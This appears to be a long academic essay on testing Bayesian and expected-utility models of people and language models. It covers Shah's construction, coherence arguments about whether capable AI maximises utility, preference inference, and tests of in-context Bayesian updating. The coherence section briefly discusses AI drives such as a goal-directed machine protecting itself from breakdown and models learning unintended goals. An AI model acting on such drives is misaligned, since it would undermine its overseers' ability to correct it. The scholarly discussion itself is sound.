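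Experiments on rapid pointing have found something close to this. Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy had people touch a target disc on a screen under time pressure. People earned points for hitting the target but lost points for touching an overlapping disc, and nobody could aim precisely enough to be sure of avoiding it. The experimenters measured how much each person's touches scattered during practice, so they could calculate the best place to aim for any penalty. When the penalty changed, people moved their aim by close to the right amount and showed little sign of learning the new position gradually. Results were less favourable in the experiments on a hidden octopus and on learning two priors, described in the previous section, where people adjusted in the right direction but by too little.

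Transfer is therefore a matter of degree and may differ between tasks. Someone who fails to adjust to a new prior may not have noticed that the prior changed, so the experimenter has to check what the person now expects. A system that passes a transfer test need not meet all four of Bowers and Davis's conditions. For example, the person who remembers 100 mornings can adjust as well as any Bayesian when carrying an umbrella becomes more or less burdensome, because the remembered proportion of 0.31 can be used however burdensome it is. A sudden move to a desert would be harder, because the memories come from the old climate.

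### Safeguards that both sides can accept

The participants disagree about how often Bayesian modellers have followed good practice, and much less about what it would be. Bowers and Davis ask for priors and likelihoods that the modeller has developed without regard to the data. Griffiths and colleagues want models to make new predictions that experimenters then test, and they name several papers that compared a Bayesian model with other kinds, one of them with seven non-Bayesian alternatives. Together with the transfer test, these demands give four safeguards:

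1. **Independent measurement.** The prior, the likelihood and the utility function come from records of the environment, from a separate task or from an earlier phase of the experiment. If one of them has to come from the behaviour under study, the modeller says so and tests the model on other behaviour.
2. **Predictions fixed beforehand.** The modeller states the range of tasks, the hypotheses that the agent considers, the decision rule, and the results that would count against the model. This prevents a failed prediction from turning into a new prior and the same conclusion.
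3. **Transfer.** The experimenter changes the prior, the reliability of the evidence or the payoffs, and checks whether behaviour shifts in the predicted direction and by the predicted amount before there has been time to relearn.
4. **Non-Bayesian rivals.** The comparison includes the best simple alternative that the researchers can think of, with access to the same information, and concentrates on cases in which the two models disagree. A penalty for flexibility prevents either from winning just because it could have fitted anything.

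Which of these safeguards matter depends on the claim. Independent measurement and advance predictions are enough to make an as-if claim testable. Comparison with rival models matters most for claims about mechanism, and transfer is relevant to both kinds of claim.

Utilities are the hardest parameters to measure independently. Public records show how long people live, and a camera could record how fast things move, but there is no comparable record of how much a goalkeeper minds standing still. Researchers have to infer that from what goalkeepers say or from their other choices, and either inference requires assumptions about what the goalkeepers believe.

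## Why some utility function fits any behaviour

In the penalty-kick example, adjusting one utility could make either of a goalkeeper's habits optimal. A modeller who is free to choose any utility function can do the same for any behaviour of any system. This matters for AI because several writers have argued that any sufficiently capable AI will maximise expected utility, and have drawn conclusions about its goals from that. If some utility function fits whatever an AI does, their prediction cannot fail, but we also cannot use it to work out what the AI will do.

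### Shah's construction

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah used a simple recipe, already known to others, that makes any policy optimal. Let a history be a complete record of what a system observes and does. Give utility 1 to every history in which the system does what its policy in fact picks at each step, and 0 to all the rest:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the policy picks at that point, and 0 otherwise

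If the system follows its policy, the resulting history has utility 1 however the world responds, so the policy's expected utility is 1 whatever the system believes. No history has a higher utility, and any history that departs from the policy even once has utility 0. The same proof works for any policy.

A walker who carries an umbrella on clear mornings and leaves it at home under dark clouds is acting foolishly, given the costs used so far. The same behaviour is optimal under Shah's function, which depends only on whether the walker did what this walker does, not on rain or wet clothes. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a creature that twitches on the ground. The recipe describes this creature as wanting exactly that series of twitches, which is different from wanting to twitch as much as possible. A machine that wanted to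 twitch as much as possible would have a reason to protect itself from breaking down, but the creature has no such reason, because any breakdown it suffers is part of a history with utility 1.

Systems that act at random need a different utility function, because a strict maximiser randomises only between options of equal value. Under the softmax rule, the modeller can set the utility of each action to log π(a | h) / β, where π(a | h) is the probability of that action after history h. Multiplying by β and exponentiating then recovers the original probabilities. If a walker takes the umbrella on 70% of mornings, regardless of how the sky looks, setting β = 1 gives utilities of −0.36 for carrying it and −1.20 for leaving it.

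Some utility function fits even a complete account of what the system would do in every possible situation, including those that never arise. The function above doesn't, because after one departure from the policy every remaining history has utility 0, so the function doesn't determine what the system would do next. The modeller can fix this by awarding one point for each step at which the action matches the policy, over a fixed number of steps. The policy is then the only optimal one from every starting point, and learning more about counterfactual behaviour only specifies more of the utility function.

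Some critics have replied that the claim of expected-utility maximisation does have content once we specify all the counterfactual behaviour, and Shah has agreed. This is right if we limit what counts as an outcome, but without a limit some utility function still fits any behaviour. Suppose a traveller would choose San Francisco over San Jose, Oakland over San Francisco, and San Jose over Oakland. If utility depends only on the city, San Francisco must have a higher utility than San Jose, Oakland than San Francisco, and San Jose than Oakland, which is impossible. But if an outcome may include the rejected alternative, "Oakland when I could have had San Francisco" differs from "Oakland when I could have had San Jose". The three choices then involve six different outcomes, and the modeller can fit them by giving 1 to the three chosen and 0 to the others.

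### The argument from exploitation

The three cities come from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* quotes his warning that someone with these preferences will "waste a lot of money on taxi rides". If each ride costs $20, and the traveller always values being in the better city more than $20, three rides cost $60 and end back in San Jose, where they began. In *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), Omohundro concluded more generally that an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, or else it is open to exploitation, which means losing resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), where someone pays a penny to go round in a circle and end up with the original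 slice of pizza. Yudkowsky calls this strategy dominated because another available strategy, keeping the slice and the penny, does strictly better.

The mathematical core is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each of several outcomes. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
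- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when that chance is low enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other 50% brings the same C in both cases, and likewise for other percentages.

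An agent that satisfies all four axioms acts as if it maximises expected utility. Using this result to make useful predictions about AI requires three more premises, which the philosopher Adam Bales distinguished in 2023. The first, exploitability, is that an agent violating any of the axioms will accept some series of trades that leads to a sure loss. The second, avoidance, is that highly capable AI will not be exploitable, since developers and competition will have removed such flaws. The third, informativeness, is that knowing an AI acts as an expected-utility maximiser helps us predict what it will do.

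### What the critics dispute

Shah disputes that the theorem is informative about whether an AI will pursue goals. A machine that always picks the option labelled "A" maximises some utility function and nobody can exploit it, yet it doesn't seem to pursue a goal. Shah thinks people are likely to build AI that pursues goals, but says the reasons are facts about the builders and their methods, which cannot be derived from the theorem.

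Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, reached a similar conclusion in 2019 by trying to define incoherent behaviour. The axioms concern hypothetical choices at a single moment between lotteries with known probabilities, whereas an actual AI makes one series of choices over time, with imperfect information. If the outcomes are whole histories, Shah's construction applies and no behaviour is incoherent. If the outcomes are momentary states of the world, paying to travel in a circle looks incoherent, but the framework can no longer express some reasonable goals. For example, an author may want at least one person to read a certain book in every year of the next thousand, and the state of the world in any single year doesn't determine whether that goal is met.

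Ngo adds that even the version with momentary states rules out very little behaviour. An agent may do anything if it is indifferent between all states or has a strange enough prior. A traveller who comes home after a circular trip also has at least some new memories, so isn't in quite the same state as before. People ignore such differences when they judge one another, but no axiom requires an AI to ignore them.

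Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's logic that some utility function always fits, but proposed that calling a system a maximiser is informative because modelling it that way is only sometimes the best way to predict it. To predict the twitching robot, one could write a program that models the whole world and finds the action that best brings about the robot's actual history, but a program that prints "twitch" over and over is much shorter and just as accurate. A chess program, by contrast, is far easier to predict by asking which move would help it win than by tracing its code by hand. Shah objected that this may tell us more about the observer than about the system, since people with little technical knowledge may predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want things. This objection is stronger if "best" means best for a particular person than if everyone compares the same descriptions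 against the same data.

Grace disputes the inference that coherence tells us nothing because any behaviour fits some utility function. Grace argues first that pressure towards coherence can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible, and second that coherence is a relation between what an agent does and what it internally prefers and believes. In Grace's example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening. An observer could count this as coherent by supposing that the program likes agreeing to offers. But if the program really wants its user to have a gym membership and more money, and weighs these wants inconsistently from one comparison to the next, it is failing by its own standards. The program, its makers and its users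 then all have a reason to change it. Grace expects such changes to produce a less conflicted version of the same program, and rarely a creature that wants an exact series of twitches.

Ngo replied that nobody has a satisfactory account of what these internal preferences are, and that Grace's own tentative definition still relies on behaviour. He compared utilities to health points in a video game, which capture something real about injury but would be a poor guide to building an artificial liver. Grace also says the pressure towards coherence may be weak, since people remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that it may not apply to entities without preferences of the relevant kind. If Grace is right, whether a trained model is coherent depends partly on its internal mechanisms, so a record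 of its choices is not enough to settle the question.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the claim that agents who violate the expected-utility axioms must be exploitable. Thornley's main target is completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday in Rome to the same holiday with $10 less, but has no preference between either of these and a holiday in Oslo. It isn't indifferent, because adding a small bonus to Oslo would not make the agent prefer it to Rome. The agent might swap Rome for Oslo and then Oslo for the poorer version of Rome, losing $10 for nothing. It can avoid this sure loss, while still violating completeness, by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down.

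Bales thinks the argument for completeness may survive when the aim is only to model behaviour, but finds a gap in the argument for continuity. Someone who will not accept any risk of a disaster, however small, will pay a penny to eliminate a one-in-a-million risk, or even a one-in-a-billion risk. This may seem unwise, but it is not a guaranteed loss, because the penny buys a lower risk of disaster.

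Bales also disputes the claim that AI will avoid exploitable behaviour. Suppose three company directors rank three plans as X, Y, Z; as Y, Z, X; and as Z, X, Y. By majority vote the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so in principle an outsider could lead it in circles. Companies under heavy competitive pressure still vote this way, presumably because the danger is slight or the benefits of voting outweigh it. *AI prediction case study 5* argues that an AI agent that is exploitable in theory may likewise not be exploited much in practice. Full protection would also take an impractical amount of computation, since the agent would have to calculate expected utility exactly over a detailed set of possible worlds. Bales concludes that development may push AI closer to the expected-utility ideal, mostly in situations where exploitation is a real danger.

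Defenders of the argument have a good answer to the charge that it is empty. Training programs score results, and a system that keeps paying to travel in circles scores worse, so training should remove the preference for doing so before it becomes established. But this answer relies on what training rewards. It is an argument for a particular restriction on the utility function, and its strength varies with the training method. Bales also suggests restricting the utility function using knowledge of how developers build AI.

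### How beliefs and utilities trade off

Restricting the utility function is not enough if the modeller may still choose the beliefs. In the expected-utility formula each utility appears only as a product with a probability, so a modeller can raise one and lower the other. Let k(s) be any positive number for each state s, and define

P'(s) = P(s) k(s) / Z and u'(a, s) = u(a, s) / k(s)

where Z, the sum of P(s) k(s) over all the states, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the new expected utility every k(s) cancels:

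EU'(a) = Σ P'(s) u'(a, s) = EU(a) / Z

Since rescaling changes no decision, the two agents make the same choices.

In the umbrella example, take k = 9 for rain and k = 1 for dry weather. The first walker keeps the earlier prior of 0.1 for rain and the utilities of −1 for carrying an umbrella and −5 for getting wet. The second walker's prior for rain is 0.9 / 1.8, or 0.5, and their utilities are −0.56 for getting wet, −0.11 for carrying an umbrella in the rain and −1 for carrying one when it is dry. The second walker therefore thinks rain is more likely than the first does, but minds getting wet less than carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Both walkers use Bayes' rule and agree about how often dark clouds precede rain and how often they precede dry days.

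| Morning | First walker: P(rain) | EU of carrying | EU of leaving | Second walker: P(rain) | EU of carrying | EU of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky not yet seen | 0.10 | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.56 | −0.28 |
| Dark clouds | 0.31 | −1.00 | −1.54 | 0.80 | −0.29 | −0.44 |
| No dark clouds | 0.03 | −1.00 | −0.14 | 0.20 | −0.82 | −0.11 |

Both walkers carry the umbrella only under dark clouds. They remain equivalent after updating because k multiplies the posterior just as it multiplies the prior. New evidence about the weather will therefore never make them act differently, as long as they agree on the likelihoods and their options stay the same. Similarly, a language model that refuses a request may be treating harm as likely, or as unlikely but very bad, and we cannot tell which from its refusals alone.

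Assuming that carrying an umbrella is equally unpleasant in all weather rules out every walker but the first, because k must then be the same in both states. Economists often make assumptions of this kind, but the walkers' choices do not support them.

Assuming a fixed rule for random errors can also help distinguish the two walkers. Under the softmax rule with β = 5, the first walker carries the umbrella on 94% of cloudy mornings and 1.3% of clear ones. To match the 94%, the second walker needs a β of about 17, and would then carry the umbrella on fewer than one clear morning in 200,000. We could tell them apart from a long enough record, provided that people's errors follow the softmax rule with a constant β.

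Some utilities cannot be recovered from behaviour even when the choice rule is known exactly. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) gives the example of a machine operator deciding whether to keep or replace an engine. At low mileage, keeping it has a reward of 1 and replacing it −0.5. At high mileage, the rewards are 0.2 and −0.5. Rawat computes the optimal policy under the penalised training objective described in the first section, then infers the rewards from that policy. The recovered rewards are 0.24 and −1.26 at low mileage, and 0.30 and −0.40 at high mileage. The difference between the two actions is correct at each mileage, and the operator's choices depend only on that difference. But the recovered reward for keeping the engine is slightly higher at high mileage than at low mileage, whereas the true reward is much lower. Someone who used the recovered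 rewards to predict whether the operator would pay for a lower-mileage engine could therefore reach the opposite of the right answer.

### Goals and planning errors

So far the agent has chosen well according to its own preferences, apart from random mistakes. Real agents also make systematic mistakes, and a modeller who allows for them gains another free parameter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how much this matters when a machine is built to learn a person's goals from their behaviour.

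Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which serves as the utility function, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner represents all the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy if p(R) equals that policy. Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the complete policy and how the environment works, so watching for longer would not help. They add, drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, that whatever a helper does on the person's behalf, some compatible reward function makes the helper's shortfall at least half the worst possible.

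Scientists usually deal with an excess of hypotheses by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, and show that several absurd pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action the person in fact takes and 0 for the others
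- a planner that takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for each action the person in fact takes and 0 for the others

The pair with a reward of 1 for each actual action is Shah's construction again. It can be specified briefly, without listing everything the person does, if a short program with a sensible goal and a sensible planner generates the behaviour. A slightly longer program can then run that one and give a reward of 1 to whatever action comes out. Each absurd pair therefore needs only a few extra instructions.

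Simplicity also cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the description. In the umbrella example, the reversed walker likes being wet and carrying an umbrella, with utilities of 5 and 1, and always picks the act with the lowest expected utility. This walker takes the umbrella under dark clouds and leaves it on clear mornings, just like the original.

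Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must include every human bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce that difference. Their other results depend on the programming language, since it affects the length of a program, and one could invent a language in which the correct pair is the shortest. The results hold for languages that can express operations such as "take the negative" briefly, as ordinary ones can.

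People still often agree about what others want and what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observing behaviour alone cannot supply these assumptions. Assumptions that suit people may not apply to a trained model, so anyone modelling it needs to say in advance which planning errors it may make.

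### How a restriction restores content

Economists face the same problem with shoppers, and deal with it by restricting what utility can depend on. Suppose it depends only on the bundle of goods, and that more of any good is better. When an apple costs 1 and a banana costs 2, a shopper spends her budget of 5 on one apple and two bananas. When the prices are swapped, she spends the same budget on two apples and one banana. No utility function of this kind fits both choices, because each time the other bundle cost only 4, leaving her enough to buy another piece of fruit.

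No increasing utility function fits both purchases. At the first prices, (2,1) cost only 4, and the remaining 1 would have bought another apple. The shopper could therefore have bought (3,1) but chose (1,2), so u(1,2) ≥ u(3,1) > u(2,1). At the second prices, (1,2) cost only 4, and the remaining 1 would have bought another banana. Hence u(2,1) ≥ u(1,3) > u(1,2), which contradicts the first inequality.

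The general rule is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. A shopper reveals a preference for x over y by buying x when y costs no more, or through a chain of such purchases leading from x to y. Under GARP, a shopper who has revealed a preference for x over y never buys y when x costs less. According to Rawat, Paul Samuelson introduced the basic idea in 1938, Hendrik Houthakker extended it to chains in 1950, and Sydney Afriat proved the central theorem in 1967. By Afriat's theorem, a finite set of purchases fits a concave utility function, roughly one in which extra goods add less and less utility, if and only if the purchases satisfy GARP. In the theorem's usual form, the function is also increasing.

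The proof builds the utility function directly. For each purchase i, with prices p_i and bundle x_i, look for a utility level U_i and a positive number λ_i such that, for every pair of purchases,

U_j ≤ U_i + λ_i (p_i·x_j − p_i·x_i)

Here p_i·x_j is what bundle j would have cost at the prices of purchase i. If such numbers exist, we can define the utility of any bundle x as the smallest of the values U_i + λ_i (p_i·x − p_i·x_i) over all the purchases. If the shopper could have afforded x at purchase i, the bracket is zero or negative, so the utility of x is at most U_i, the utility of the bundle the shopper bought. Every purchase is therefore optimal. For the shopper above, the inequalities become U_2 ≤ U_1 − λ_1 and U_1 ≤ U_2 − λ_2. Adding them gives λ_1 + λ_2 ≤ 0, which is impossible because λ_1 and λ_2 are positive. Afriat showed that suitable numbers exist exactly when GARP holds.

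The restriction also lets us predict, from the first purchase alone, which bundles the shopper will avoid at the second prices. With 5 to spend, the shopper can buy up to 2.5 apples and spend the rest on bananas. Buying 1.67 apples or more would violate GARP, because the shopper could have afforded that bundle the first time but chose (1,2), which now costs less than the new bundle. The hypothesis therefore excludes a third of the possible purchases, and a shopper who picked a point on the budget line at random would violate GARP a third of the time. If the second budget had the same prices as the first and twice the money, GARP would exclude nothing on the new budget line, so passing the test would be no evidence for the hypothesis.

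The contradiction depends on two assumptions, that more is better and that utility depends only on the goods. Without the first, a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles may buy anything. Without the second, utility may also depend on prices, and a utility function can then explain the contradictory purchases. This shopper bought more of whichever fruit was more expensive, perhaps because a high price seemed a sign of quality. Applying the method to a language model requires further assumptions because, as Rawat points out, such tests treat the prompt as a budget and the generated text as the chosen bundle.

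### Which restrictions suit a trained model

For a trained model, the closest equivalent of the economist's bundles is a list of outcomes that the modeller names in advance. For a coding model, the list might contain which tests pass and how much computing time the work takes. An outcome can span a period of time, so the list for the author in Ngo's example can include whether somebody read the book every year. But once the list is fixed, the modeller can't rescue a failed prediction by splitting one outcome into two.

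The modeller can partly justify such a list of outcomes by looking at what training rewards. If the training program scores only the test results, two runs with the same results get the same score, and the score gives the model no reason to prefer one to the other. Likewise, two random series of twitches count as the same outcome if no training process would score them differently. But a model can also learn to favour something that merely accompanied high scores, such as short files. A failed prediction may therefore mean that the list was wrong and that the model has a goal the modeller did not think of. The modeller can then test a new list, but only on new behaviour.

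A stricter option is to let utility depend only on the results of actions, not on the actions themselves. This blocks Shah's construction, which rewards the system for its own actions. The restriction is reasonable for a model whose training scored only an end result, such as a won game or a working program. It is much less reasonable for a chatbot, because when human raters score an answer, the answer is both the action and the thing they score. Developers may also train a model to follow rules about actions, such as never lying even when a lie would lead to a better result. Someone who assumed that only results matter would misread such a model as irrational, or would credit it with a peculiar view of the results. If training scored both actions and results, the modeller needs to name beforehand the few features of actions that may count, such as whether a statement is false.

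Requiring the utility function to be simple takes the fewest assumptions about what the model cares about. A network has a limited number of weights and cannot store a separate response to every possible history, so whatever determines its behaviour must be far more compact than a complete list of its actions. But a compact rule need not be a goal, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that simplicity cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite when the planner is also free to vary. The modeller therefore has to fix the beliefs and the planner first, for example by making the planner a softmax chooser with a stated β. The modeller can then compare how well a short utility function and other short descriptions predict choices that were not used to fit them. For the machine that always picks the option labelled "A", "picks A" would be the better description.

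## Whether language models predict and update as Bayesians

Inferring a model's goals from its choices requires first establishing its beliefs. Language models seem promising for this because they output probabilities directly and their training objective is known, so researchers doing rational analysis do not have to guess it.

### Predicting errors from the training objective

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked which output a next-word predictor will favour for a given input. It is the one that maximises P(output | input), and by Bayes' rule this is also the one that maximises

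P(input | output) × P(output)

In a task such as decoding a cipher, only one output fits the input, so the likelihood alone should determine the answer and P(output) should not matter. But a trained network estimates the likelihood imperfectly, so several outputs remain possible, and the network is biased toward the more common text.

As an invented example, suppose a model has to count 29 letters, and its unreliable internal tally favours 29 over 30 by 3 to 1. If 30 is five times as common in text as 29, the posterior odds favour 30 by 5 to 3, and the model gets the answer wrong. If there are 30 letters and the tally favours 30 by 3 to 1, the posterior odds favour the right answer by 15 to 1. A tally that favoured the right number by 100 to 1 would get both cases right. McCoy and colleagues make a rational-analysis claim that training on next-word prediction should produce errors of this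 kind. They do not claim that the network computes a prior and a likelihood.

McCoy and colleagues tested it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with three sets of sentences: 100 from a news site, the same sentences with some words swapped for improbable ones, and the altered sentences with their words shuffled. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was a shuffled one. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. The gap was even wider in the counting test described earlier. They also correctly predicted that the probability of the input would matter less than that of the output. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in the cipher, it scored 21% on probable inputs and 11% on improbable ones.

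McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, a newer OpenAI model also trained to reason before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Earlier models had also done much worse on rare versions of a task, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word, than on common ones, but o1 did about equally well on both. The gap returned when the researchers made some tasks harder, for instance by asking o1 to sort words that all began with "i".

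McCoy and colleagues count both results in favour of their approach. They say o1 does well because its developers trained it to reason, and still favours probable text because it was probably also trained to predict the next word. They conclude that an analysis must cover every kind of optimisation that shaped a system. This is sensible, but it takes away some of the approach's advantage over theories of the mind. Unless a theorist says beforehand how strong each objective's effects should be, they can attribute the effects that persist to one objective and those that fade to the other.

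Tests on later models bear only indirectly on McCoy and colleagues' prediction about answers. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o had to decode "udnler" by moving each letter back three places. It decoded each letter correctly, which gives "rakibo", but then wrote "ranker". One error proves little, but this is the kind their analysis predicts, since "ranker" is more probable text than "rakibo". *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) found that models counted rare letters in random strings more accurately than common ones, and suggests that rare letters distract the network less because they carry less information. This result is compatible with the prediction about answers, but it contradicts the broader claim that common things are easier. The paper's explanation still needs its own test.

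In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% of the time with a high reasoning setting. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either setting. The experiment did not vary how common the right number was, and at 99% accuracy it could hardly have revealed a difference. The near-perfect score doesn't refute the prediction that models do better when the right answer is more probable, because that effect should vanish as counting becomes more accurate. A fair test on current models needs tasks hard enough to produce errors. If models did just as well on those tasks when the right answer was improbable, the prediction would be false for those models.

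### Learning from examples as inference about a hidden task

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Kenya:", it continues with "Nairobi". Researchers call this in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that it is inference about a hidden variable. A training document usually keeps to one subject and format, so a network that works out what they are can predict the rest of the document better. The examples in a prompt also have something in common, and the same ability lets the network infer it:

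P(answer | examples) = Σ P(answer | task, examples) × P(task | examples)

The sum is over possible tasks. Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset with this structure and trained two network designs on it. Both learned from examples in the prompt, and their accuracy depended on the order of the examples, as it does in large language models.

If the hypothesis that language models predict and update as Bayesians is stated loosely, no evidence could refute it, because every word-by-word predictor satisfies it. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible text by multiplying its successive forecasts. Its forecast for the next word therefore equals the probability of the prompt followed by that word, divided by the probability of the prompt. This is perfect Bayesian conditioning with respect to the model's own distribution. Even a program that always predicts a coin will land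 on the opposite side from last time meets this standard.

The claim that a language model updates as a Bayesian is more testable when it specifies which hypotheses the model considers. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) illustrates why. Suppose a hidden rule produces 2, 16 and 4 from the numbers up to 100. Both "even numbers" and "powers of two" fit, but there are 50 even numbers and only six powers of two from 2 upwards, so these three random draws are about 580 times as probable under the narrower rule. The models tested were not sensitive to this difference. They may not have known which numbers belong to which category, or they may have been considering different hypotheses from the researchers'. The second explanation could reconcile any answer with Bayesian updating, so the paper also tested whether the models' knowledge of the hypotheses accounted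 for the failure.

Researchers can choose the hypotheses and the prior for some networks. *Position* (Müller, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes prior-fitted networks, which learn only from artificial datasets. A program draws a hypothesis from a chosen prior, then draws data from that hypothesis, and the network learns to predict data that the program has held back. The exact Bayesian forecast under that prior has the lowest possible loss, so anyone testing the network knows in advance what it should predict.

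Nobody wrote down a prior for internet text, so researchers have to infer a language model's prior from its behaviour. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small models from Google and Meta random strings of letters and asked which of 26 cipher shifts had produced them. The strings contained no evidence about the shift, so any preference had to come from the model. Each model had its own pattern of preferences. In this experiment the fitted prior is close to a plain average of the model's log-odds, so some prior would have fitted whatever the models did. Cheng and colleagues therefore offer it as a summary and do not assume that the models are Bayesian. Using the fitted prior to predict answers on strings that contain evidence of a known strength would test whether they are.

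### The martingale property

A series of observations is exchangeable if reordering it doesn't change its probability, so that heads-heads-heads-tails is as probable as tails-heads-heads-heads. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who treats an endless series of coin tosses as exchangeable forecasts as if the coin had a fixed but unknown bias, with some prior over that bias. For such data, assuming exchangeability fixes the hypotheses, which are the possible biases, but allows any prior over them.

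Take a uniform prior, under which every bias is equally likely. After h heads and t tails, the forecast for heads is (h + 1) / (h + t + 2). After three heads and one tail it is 4/6, or 0.667. If the next toss is heads, the forecast rises to 5/7, or 0.714, and if it is tails, the forecast falls to 4/7, or 0.571. The agent gives the first of these a probability of 2/3 and the second a probability of 1/3, so on average it expects its next forecast to be

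2/3 × 0.714 + 1/3 × 0.571 = 0.667

which is the forecast it already has. This is the martingale property. An agent that expected to be more confident of heads after one more toss should be more confident now.

Any word-by-word predictor meets part of this requirement, because its present forecast for any one toss, say the sixth, is by definition the average of the forecasts it might have after the fifth. The testable part is that its forecast for the fifth toss must equal its forecast for the sixth and every later toss. The table applies the requirement to three forecasters that have seen heads, heads, heads, tails. The second starts at 0.5 and moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards each result. The third gives a probability of 0.9 to the opposite of the last result.

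| Forecaster | Heads on next toss | Forecast after a head | Forecast after a tail | Average later forecast | Does order matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.667 | 0.714 | 0.571 | 0.667 | No |
| Moves a tenth of the way | 0.572 | 0.615 | 0.515 | 0.572 | Yes |
| Expects the opposite | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.180 | Yes |

The third forecaster fails, and no choice of prior can save the claim that it treats the tosses as exchangeable. Under any prior over the bias, the forecast for every future toss is the same number, the posterior mean of the bias. Changing the prior changes the forecasts for all future tosses equally. The model of speed perception could not be refuted this way, because its builders could accommodate contrary data by choosing a new prior. A defender can drop exchangeability and say that the forecaster allows for the coin's bias changing over time,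 but that is a different hypothesis that needs its own predictions.

Passing the martingale test is weaker evidence than failing it. The second forecaster passes even though it gives recent tosses more weight. Its forecast would have been 0.599 instead of 0.572 if the tail had come first instead of last. A test that reorders the data detects this dependence on order.

### What the tests found

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave language models 50 simulated coin tosses and had each model continue the series many times. They then checked whether the models' forecasts drifted more than those of a Bayesian with a uniform prior would. The choice of prior hardly affected the comparison, because 50 tosses outweigh most priors. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 was the main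 exception. Over 100 further tosses, more models drifted outside that range.

The models did worse on other data. When the observations were numbers from a bell curve, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a version written in words, which described whether each of 80 patients had a symptom and whether each had a disease. Falck and colleagues also found that for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, uncertainty about a coin's bias shrank too slowly as the number of tosses grew.

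Falck and colleagues considered in advance how much error to allow. If a model has a small chance p of erring at each step, the chance that it errs at least once in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)^m. With p at 1%, that is 22% over 25 tosses and 63% over 100. Almost any approximate Bayesian could therefore appear to fail over a long series, so they kept the series short and discounted outliers. This makes GPT-4's failures over 25 tosses stronger evidence against approximate Bayesian behavior than the general drift over 100.

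These failures have practical consequences. Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that asks a model to fill in the results of the last 50 patients in a trial. If the model breaks the martingale property, its forecast for a given patient can depend on how many imaginary patients it has already generated. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, extends the point to simulated survey respondents and advises researchers to generate each one independently, without feeding earlier answers back into the prompt.

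In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same ordinary multiple-choice question repeatedly in one sequence. They read its probability for each option directly from the network. The average forecast drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently drawn answers into the prompt removed most of the drift, and further training with a penalty for inconsistency also reduced it.

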